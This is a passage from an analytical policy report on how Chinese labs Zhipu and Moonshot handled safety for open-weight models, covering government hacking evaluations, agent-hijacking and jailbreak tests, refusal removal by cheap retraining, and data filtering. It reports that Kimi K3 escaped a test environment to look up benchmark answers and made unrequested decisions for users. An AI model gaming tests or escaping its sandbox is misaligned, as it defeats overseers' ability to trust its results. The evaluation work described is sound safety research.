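In May 2024, more than a year before Europe's rules took effect, Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. By signing, it promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

### What Zhipu has published since Seoul

Zhipu appears never to have published a framework of its own. Elmgren and colleagues judged in October 2025 that it had not fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute still found no framework in July 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, sixteen months after the Seoul deadline, and the safety nonprofit SaferAI says that no framework accompanied it. The nearest substitute is the companion on open-weight models that three Zhipu employees wrote with Concordia AI. It came out in November 2026, five months after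 GLM-5.2, and doesn't commit the company to anything.

In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu stated that the released version of its latest flagship was the one that had gone through its final safety evaluations. This is good practice, because further training after a test can change a model's capabilities. But the answer doesn't show which dangers Zhipu had tested for, or what result would have delayed the release.

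The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release and looked for results from Zhipu to compare with its own. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu had published scores for coding and general ability but none for hacking, resistance to attacks on agents, or refusing harmful requests.

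Zhipu could hardly claim that it lacked the money. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, and CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. The 80 extra days of expert testing in the earlier hypothetical case would have cost $400,000, about 0.4 percent of that revenue, and writing down which results would stop a release costs much less.

### How capable GLM-5.2 was

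CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, it used a statistical method from educational testing, fitted to results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task 20 percent of the time, a model 400 points better solves it about 71 percent of the time.

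On this scale, GLM-5.2 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. That put it about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking, whereas Chinese models usually lag further in hacking than overall. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, so the hacking estimate doesn't depend on one government's tests.

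The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent. CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters for these tests, so blocked requests would not hide what the models could do.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known browser flaws) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
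| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | about 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though except in hacking, its differences from DeepSeek V4-Pro were within the margin of error. Zhipu had advertised it as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that developers cannot train towards.

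Zhipu's overstatement is relevant to how careful it was. If the company believed its model was close to Opus 4.8, it had reason to test the model for danger about as thoroughly as Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8, and to publish the results.

### Hijacked agents and harmful requests

CAISI tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, trying four malicious tasks through each of the three. For each model, it picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2.

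CAISI then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The test covered just one malicious task and one route of attack, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models. The result is encouraging for a business that lets the model handle its email, but it does not apply when the user is the attacker.

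CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so those answers would not have been much use to an attacker.

But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required building a working attack step by step, with no malicious purpose stated, it refused none of them. GLM-5.2 may still refuse such tasks occasionally, since a model that refused a quarter of them would accept all ten about 6 percent of the time. It is very unlikely to refuse half of them, since the chance of ten acceptances would then be one in a thousand. CAISI inferred that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks unless the user's wording is openly malicious.

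GLM-5.2 blocked a larger share of sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but a much smaller share than the American ones. CAISI charts the rates but gives no percentages in its text. It recorded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show whether GLM-5.2 could have helped anyone make a weapon.

Zhipu could object to the comparison because CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights. CAISI did not try Zhipu's own online service, which may block more. The comparison is unfair as a measure of how well Zhipu trained its model to refuse, but it is the right one for judging what a criminal can get, because anyone who downloads the weights gets them without filters. If anything, it makes GLM-5.2 look safer than it is, since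 CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and users who run it themselves can remove them.

### SaferAI's harsher finding

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, according to The Next Web. Dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful applications. SaferAI estimated that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology.

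On hacking, this conflicts little with CAISI's report, although the report found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests and did better than other Chinese models. CAISI got those refusals when it asked for help with openly criminal purposes. When it set practical tasks without such a purpose, it counted no refusals either.

CAISI's more favorable remarks about GLM-5.2 also compare it with a weak group, other Chinese models. Suppose two of those models each refuse 5 of 100 sensitive questions, GLM-5.2 refuses 20, and an American model refuses 80. GLM-5.2 would refuse four times as many questions as either of the other Chinese models but still answer four out of five.

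The biology results are harder to reconcile, because CAISI found some refusals where SaferAI found none. The most likely explanation is the choice of questions. CAISI selected queries for their sensitivity, while a dual-use task can look like ordinary laboratory work. If so, SaferAI's result is a better guide to how the model would respond to a competent attacker, who would present the work as legitimate research.

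However, it is weaker evidence that Zhipu was careless. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question, and a model that refused all dual-use biology would be useless to the researcher. Companies that run their own models can check who the customer is. A developer that publishes the weights has to choose one level of strictness for everybody, and Zhipu chose a permissive one.

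### How Hugging Face used the model

Hugging Face was an early beneficiary of that choice. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, its security staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent the log to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

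The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and any stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

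This is a very strong case for open weights, because the victim was a real company in an emergency and the better-guarded models had failed to help it. Hugging Face drew a modest lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The Hugging Face case is a clearer argument for open weights than for the model's lack of refusals. Hugging Face needed a model that would read and explain attack code, whereas CAISI's ten tasks involved writing attacks. Both require the same knowledge, however, and no developer has found a reliable way to allow one without the other.

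Developers can also help defenders by giving vetted organisations access to their models. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted organisations. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the company's own researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Vetted access works well for a planned search for flaws, but it would have suited Hugging Face less, because the firm wanted to keep its credentials off other people's servers.

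Nobody can yet weigh this benefit against the harm. Defenders can report that GLM-5.2 helped them, but attackers who use it have good reason to hide it. Even with a record of 17,000 actions, Hugging Face could not tell at first which model had driven the attack, or whether it was an open model.

### What changed with GLM-5.3

Zhipu was more cautious with its next model, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The size of the improvement may have surprised Zhipu, but the company intended some improvement, since Axios also reported that it had trained the model on hacking tasks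 in controlled environments.

According to the card, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, it completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, against 39 for GLM-5.2. These numbers look trustworthy because CAISI had independently measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench with a slightly different set-up. Zhipu also described its testing conditions in detail, but it included no biology tests or refusal rates and did not state what score would have been too high to publish.

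The card has implications for GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model and all of its gains came from further training. By August, that training had more than doubled the ExploitBench score of a model whose weights Zhipu had made public in June. A well-funded group could in principle also train the June weights to score higher. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released therefore understate what somebody could eventually do with it, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to test modified copies.

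Zhipu said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*. Only the training stays with the weights once people download them. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie called the model "ready for cyber defense" on X, as quoted in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

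Outside tests suggest that the training was weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, and the same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Zhipu, and it also compared a full commercial service with a downloadable model. This criticism applies less to its capability figures. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench scores measured by Zhipu and CAISI are similarly close, at 54.4 and 57.2 percent respectively.

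*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The lack of attributed attacks does weaken the case for expecting immediate disaster, but the weights had been public for little more than a month by then, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that victims often won't know which model an attacker used.

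### Three verdicts on GLM-5.2

Zhipu broke its Seoul promise to publish a framework, and sixteen months after the deadline it released its flagship model GLM-5.2 without one. As a result, nobody can check whether Zhipu is keeping its other promise, to withhold any model that is too dangerous. Zhipu never published a limit, so no result from CAISI or SaferAI could show that GLM-5.2 exceeded it.

There is no sign that Zhipu broke Chinese law, and it probably didn't have to file anything to publish the weights. Even if it had filed, the required tests would not have caught the problem. They check whether a model refuses obviously illegal requests, the kind GLM-5.2 handled best in CAISI's hacking tests, and include nothing like the ten practical tasks it never refused.

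If the benchmark is the practice of Western leaders, the fairest comparison is with what a leader did when its own model first reached the same level, which for hacking means Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic sold that model to the general public, so by this standard GLM-5.2's hacking ability alone was no reason to keep it from ordinary users. But Anthropic kept the weights private, whereas Zhipu published them without any test results to show that this was safe. Zhipu would look ordinary compared with Mistral, which has no framework either.

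| | Seoul promise | Chinese law | Practice of Western leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | required, and missing | not required | usual, and missing |
| Tests for hacking and biological dangers | required, but Zhipu published none | not required | usual, but Zhipu published none |
| Publishing the weights | depends on a limit that Zhipu never set | allowed | no direct precedent, since the leaders keep their flagships closed |
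| Verdict | promise broken | no known breach | falls short |

Of the three benchmarks, only the comparison with leading Western developers becomes stricter as a model grows more capable. Zhipu would have broken its promise to publish a framework even if GLM-5.2 had been harmless, and the filing rules would have required nothing more of the company if the model had been twice as good at hacking. For GLM-5.3, the comparable Western model was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected defenders, whereas Zhipu planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

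## Moonshot and the releases of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month before Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July. According to its launch post, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), the company was still settling technical details with the firms that would host the model; the gap was not for safety reasons. UK AISI and CAISI used the time to test K3's hacking ability and published their results four days before the weights were due.

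### How well K3 could hack

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The final stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take control of the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

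The table gives the average results, with the ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on 20 on average. News coverage, such as *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), led with this gap.

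K3 completed the whole attack in "The Last Ones" without help in one of its ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average results. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done this before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. An attacker can try again after failing, and if K3's true success rate is one in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Repeating the attack is also cheap, since UK AISI estimated that a run of this length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2.

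Ten attempts with one success are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. It could plausibly be under 1 percent or over 40 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way through. In a real company, 20 failed break-ins would probably attract attention. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

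K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. As in the GLM-5.2 tests, the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. In July, a criminal could therefore use all of K3's ability but only part of the American models'.

Moonshot had paid some attention to refusals. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing family of open models, reports K3's results on their own chat-safety tests. K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for staying safe over several turns of conversation, slightly above the developers' own model, and refused 96 percent of a set of safety questions about the United Arab Emirates. Like GLM-5.2, K3 seems to have refused requests that sounded harmful but accepted technical tasks that amounted to an attack.

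### What Moonshot published before the weights

The launch post includes many results for coding, office work and image understanding, but no dangerous-capability evaluation and no refusal rates. It lists three limitations: K3 can become unstable if software drops part of its earlier reasoning, it is less pleasant to use than the best American models, and it has "excessive proactiveness". Moonshot AI explains that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends giving it stricter instructions.

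Moonshot treated this as a usability problem, but it is also a small loss of control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

A footnote in the launch post shows that Moonshot knew how a competitor handled hacking. Moonshot noted, as a caveat to its comparison, that a tenth of the tasks on one of its in-house coding benchmarks triggered the "cyber guard" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result also illustrates why a developer might not want such a guard, since it can interrupt ordinary programming.

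Moonshot had promised more detail on its evaluations in a technical report. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company published the report together with the weights. Outsiders therefore could not use it to ask for changes before the release.

Independent researchers had to do similar work for an earlier Moonshot model. *Kimi K2.5*, an evaluation by researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown, Imperial College London and five other institutions, found that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer dangerous requests. It was also more likely to flatter users, follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and cooperate with misuse. One tester then used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to reduce its refusals from 100 percent to 5 percent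 without removing its core abilities. Some of the researchers are connected to Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment.

Moonshot never signed the AIIA commitments, but its conduct with K3, at least in public, fell below their promises of testing and disclosure.

### What the filter removed from K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. Most of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this practice covered hundreds of domains. The company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the training.

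*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That reading is generous, since someone chose to include the security tasks, although they may have done so to help defenders.

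Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It announced the change about a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, so concern about regulators may have influenced the decision.

The company then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to execute arbitrary code with the software's usual defences on. The last column of the table shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

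| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Without the filter, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, from 33.3 to 90.5. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain remained, either because general coding practice also teaches hacking or because some security material got past the filter.

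Percentage points somewhat understate the effect, because scores have little room to rise near 100 percent. On the scale CAISI used for GLM-5.2, where a tenfold increase in the odds of success counts as 400 points, the unfiltered training added about 512 points and the filter removed about 140, or 27 percent. But an attacker can recover much of the loss by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, the released model would need four or five attempts to do as well as the unfiltered one did in three.

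### What an unpublished test can show

The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks, though 42 or 63 would also fit. If there were only 21, the model completed two fewer with the filter. That would be weak evidence that the filter had any effect, because two equally capable models, each with an 86 percent chance of success on each task, would differ by at least two in that direction about one time in four. The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro, ten tasks out of 21, is much too large to be luck.

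In-house tests are most reliable when a company compares two versions of its own model, because the tasks and settings are the same for both. Moonshot also had little reason to invent such a modest effect. A company trying to impress people with its filter would have reported a larger drop and not publicized that the released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks.

Outsiders cannot judge how hard the tasks are. K3 scored about the same on this test as on ExploitBench, but K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 percent on this test, might not do the same on ExploitBench. Outsiders can now run the released weights on public tests, but they cannot check the filter's effect without the unfiltered version. Publishing that version would defeat the filter's purpose, so Moonshot would have to let a body such as CAICT or UK AISI test it privately.

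Despite these limits, the comparison is more informative than most of what Chinese developers publish. Maier suggests asking other developers, both open and closed, to report the same comparison.

### The "absolute frontier" rule

Moonshot also says it aims not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company says K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

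This is Moonshot's own standard, and it measures added risk. A model passes if a more dangerous one already exists, however dangerous both are. The reasoning has some force, since an attacker who can already use the more dangerous model gains little from a weaker one. The lag between closed and open models also helps defenders. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review.

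The problem is that the limit rises whenever someone else builds a stronger model. If the best closed model's score on a hacking test rose from 40 to 95 within a year, this limit would rise too, while another developer's fixed limit would stay at 50.

| Date | Best closed model | Moonshot's rule allows | A fixed limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | anything up to 40 | anything up to 50 |
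| July | 70 | anything up to 70 | anything up to 50 |
| December | 95 | anything up to 95 | anything up to 50 |

In January, Moonshot's rule is stricter than the fixed limit. By December, it allows the company to publish a model almost twice as good at hacking as the fixed limit allows, even though the world is no better able to withstand such a model. The rule has no upper limit, so if a closed model could shut down a national power grid, Moonshot could publish a model nearly as good at it without breaking the rule.

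The rule also makes Moonshot's limit depend on what American companies release. If Anthropic or OpenAI releases a stronger model early, Moonshot may publish a stronger one too. It is unclear whether a model that only selected organisations can use, such as Mythos Preview, counts as part of the frontier. Moonshot also only "aims" to follow the rule, so it could publish a model that violates it without breaking a firm promise.

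The rule requires little. K3 would have passed easily because it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models. It would have passed even though Moonshot had published no safety tests and the safeguards let the model attempt attacks.

### Why a guarded model is a poor baseline

The best closed model is a poor baseline here, as it is in the comparison that Tse and colleagues allow, because its owner restricts what criminals can get from it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading closed models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no general way past their safeguards for less than an estimated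 $14,000. An attacker who paid that much could still lose access when the company noticed.

Suppose a closed model solves 95 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards block nearly all criminals. The best model those criminals can use freely solves 30 percent. A developer then publishes an open model that solves 80 percent. Under Moonshot's rule, this adds nothing to the frontier, but it raises the share of tasks that most criminals can use a model to solve from 30 to 80 percent.

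The better baseline is the strongest model that attackers can already use freely. This will usually be an open model, but a closed model with weak safeguards could also count. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far cheaper to break than the other two. K3 would have failed a comparison with earlier open models because it beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable of them at hacking.

K3.1 Pro does better because, on Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while the released version scored below it. The filter may therefore have kept Moonshot from publishing the most capable open hacking model at the time. This is a stronger defence of the release than the company's claim about closed models, but it rests on a difference of 4.7 points, which is a single task if the test has 21. For comparison, GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench moved by three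 points between CAISI's two assessments.

This baseline also rises over time. DeepSeek's release makes Moonshot's look acceptable, and Moonshot's could do the same for the next company's. Only a fixed capability threshold prevents this rise, and Moonshot has not announced one.

### Why filtering can outlast refusals

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported on 9 November that the model refused almost all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its refusals were easy to bypass. The filter is therefore the more important safeguard against hacking. Moonshot described it as covering only cyber-related data, which leaves only the refusals to prevent chemical and biological misuse.

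Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to change the model's behaviour. One tester did this with K2.5 in ten hours. If the training data has been filtered, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which requires suitable data, more computing power and some expertise.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the best evidence for this. It trained models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 books. They were more resistant than models with other defences in all but one comparison. Ordinary retraining did not undo the protection either, so a business that adapts such a model to its own work is unlikely to remove the safeguard by accident.

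Moonshot's filter may be much less durable, because the company applied it late. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the material that was filtered out, whereas K3.1 Pro started from K3 and kept whatever K3 had learned about security. To get the same protection, Moonshot would have to filter the data for the main training of its next model.

Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. A model is unlikely to work out the details of a dangerous pathogen from unrelated text, but a model that can repair a program can often find ways to break it. The 81 percent that survived Moonshot's filter fits this explanation.

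K3.1 Pro's size could make its missing skills easier or harder to restore. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. Larger models tend to learn new material from fewer examples, so K3.1 Pro might recover the skills quickly, but retraining it takes far more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips just to run K3, which is beyond most lone criminals but not a government or a well-funded gang.

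Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how fast K3.1 Pro relearns. Moonshot could measure this by retraining the released model on public security material and recording how much material it needs to return to 90.5 percent. The filter would be hardly more durable than the refusals if a few hundred examples were enough. But few attackers would bother if retraining took hundreds of millions of tokens, since the model they can download already solves 81 percent of the tasks.

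## Arguments about which benchmark is fair

Moonshot could publish K3.1 Pro under its own rule, but perhaps not under a fixed capability threshold. Anyone who wants to hold the company to the stricter standard has to explain why that is fair to a Chinese firm. Some argue that it is fair because the danger doesn't depend on where a developer is based. Others answer that each country governs its own companies, that Chinese firms have fewer chips and less money, or that Western methods don't fit Chinese institutions. Under a proposed compromise, countries would share a minimum standard for catastrophic risk and leave everything else to national law.

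### Equal danger and equal safeguards

An attack on a hospital does the same damage whether the attacker's model came from Beijing or San Francisco, so it seems fair to expect the same precautions from both developers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this view. It argues that the American lead is a year at most and will narrow, and that catastrophic risk from Chinese AI is nearly as worrying as that from American AI. The post calls for Chinese companies to test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them and to follow published safety policies. American companies already take such steps, which the post describes as "commendable but insufficient". The case is stronger for open-weight models, since the Chinese ones are used worldwide, and Stanford HAI thinks this may affect AI safety well beyond China.

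"Equal safeguards" could mean the same precautions or the same remaining risk. The two differ when one model is weaker, because the same precautions would leave less risk from the weaker model.

| Model | People who get past the safeguards | Success rate among them | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong closed model, well guarded | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Open model half as capable | 950 | 30% | 285 |
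| Very weak open model | 950 | 1% | about 10 |

The open model in the second row is half as capable as the closed one but leads to almost 24 times as many attacks. The very weak model has hardly any safeguards, yet does slightly less harm than the closed one. It is therefore fair for a developer that is far enough behind to have weaker safeguards, but Chinese developers are no longer that far behind in hacking, as GLM-5.3 showed.

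*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel it too. If Chinese AI is not yet as dangerous, that would excuse lighter safeguards for a while. But Kimi K3 had already exploited a loophole in its test environment, and a recent DeepSeek paper, co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that agents can behave in an "untrustworthy" way. Developers who wait until they feel a risk before preparing for it will already have published the weights.

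A harder objection is that the comparison counts only one kind of harm. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, fears a future in which a few companies control the most advanced AI and everyone else has to use weak versions. In a blog post that went viral in September 2026, he wrote that he was staying at DeepSeek partly because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply frontier AI openly and cheaply (Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). For him, publishing weights protects against a serious danger, and a comparison that counts only attacks will nearly always favour closed models.

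Liu's argument is a good reason to share most models widely, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests, because a developer can publish a model after testing it. The two concerns conflict only when a model fails the tests. The developer then has to weigh the risk that power will become concentrated over years against the risk of releasing copies that nobody can take back.

### Each country's right to govern its own companies

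In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", in which the leading companies would slow development of their most powerful models. The plan would start with independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by regulation, coordination among democracies, and finally global agreements that include China, according to Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*.

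China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American firms.

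Beijing had grounds for suspicion. Amodei said he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and continued to support export controls on advanced chips, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Some analysts already regard those controls as a slowdown the United States has imposed on China alone. Anthropic also competes with the companies that would have to slow down.

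Irene Zhang, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks many Chinese observers misread Amodei. When she explained his views to a Chinese attendee at a conference in Seoul, he found them almost too simple to believe. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look for the real motive in balance sheets and polls and expect a coordinated plan against China, so they miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. She may be right, but this would hardly reassure Beijing, because one of Amodei's sincere beliefs is that China should stay behind.

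Carr objects that proposals like Amodei's treat China as the difficult last participant in a system that America and its allies must first create, even though China already has extensive rules, assessments, filings and technical standards. The complaint is fair about who gets credit for regulating AI, but the Chinese filing tests still leave out weapons and hacking, even if China introduced them early.

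The dispute over slowing down is also separate from the one over safeguards. If every company stopped for a year, a Chinese developer six months behind would still be six months behind when work resumed. A duty to test before release does not preserve the leader's advantage in this way, because it applies first to whichever company first builds a dangerous model. Beijing can therefore reject a slowdown and accept testing without contradicting itself. Opposition to a slowdown also exists in the United States. Lee notes that President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

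Sovereignty is a strong argument about who may decide, but it can't establish which safeguard is adequate. If the CAC approved a model that could shut down a power grid, the approval would be lawful, but the model would be just as dangerous. A rival can also be right about a model's abilities, as Anthropic largely was about GLM-5.3. Suspicion of a tester's motives is a good reason to have another organization, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, repeat the test.

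A state's authority also ends at its border, but model weights can be copied abroad. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. Su likewise thinks China's central control may leave it better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster, though Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control. Even a complete shutdown in China would not stop a copy running in Brazil. Brazil could ban the model, but it has little power over the company that published it.

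Only China can easily regulate such a developer before it publishes, so sovereignty gives Beijing a responsibility as well as a right. The Interim Measures exempt services offered only abroad, but ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were weighing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. If they adopted such limits to prevent misuse, a purely Chinese decision would make foreigners safer.

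### Fewer chips and less money

A Chinese start-up could accept all the arguments about danger and still object that it can't afford the safeguards used by the leading developers. ChinaTalk, as quoted in *Another glimpse of the Chinese AI scene*, describes most parties in China's AI industry as "far more cash-constrained" than their American counterparts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's lead in computing power at about tenfold and argues that safety measures would make very little difference to the race.

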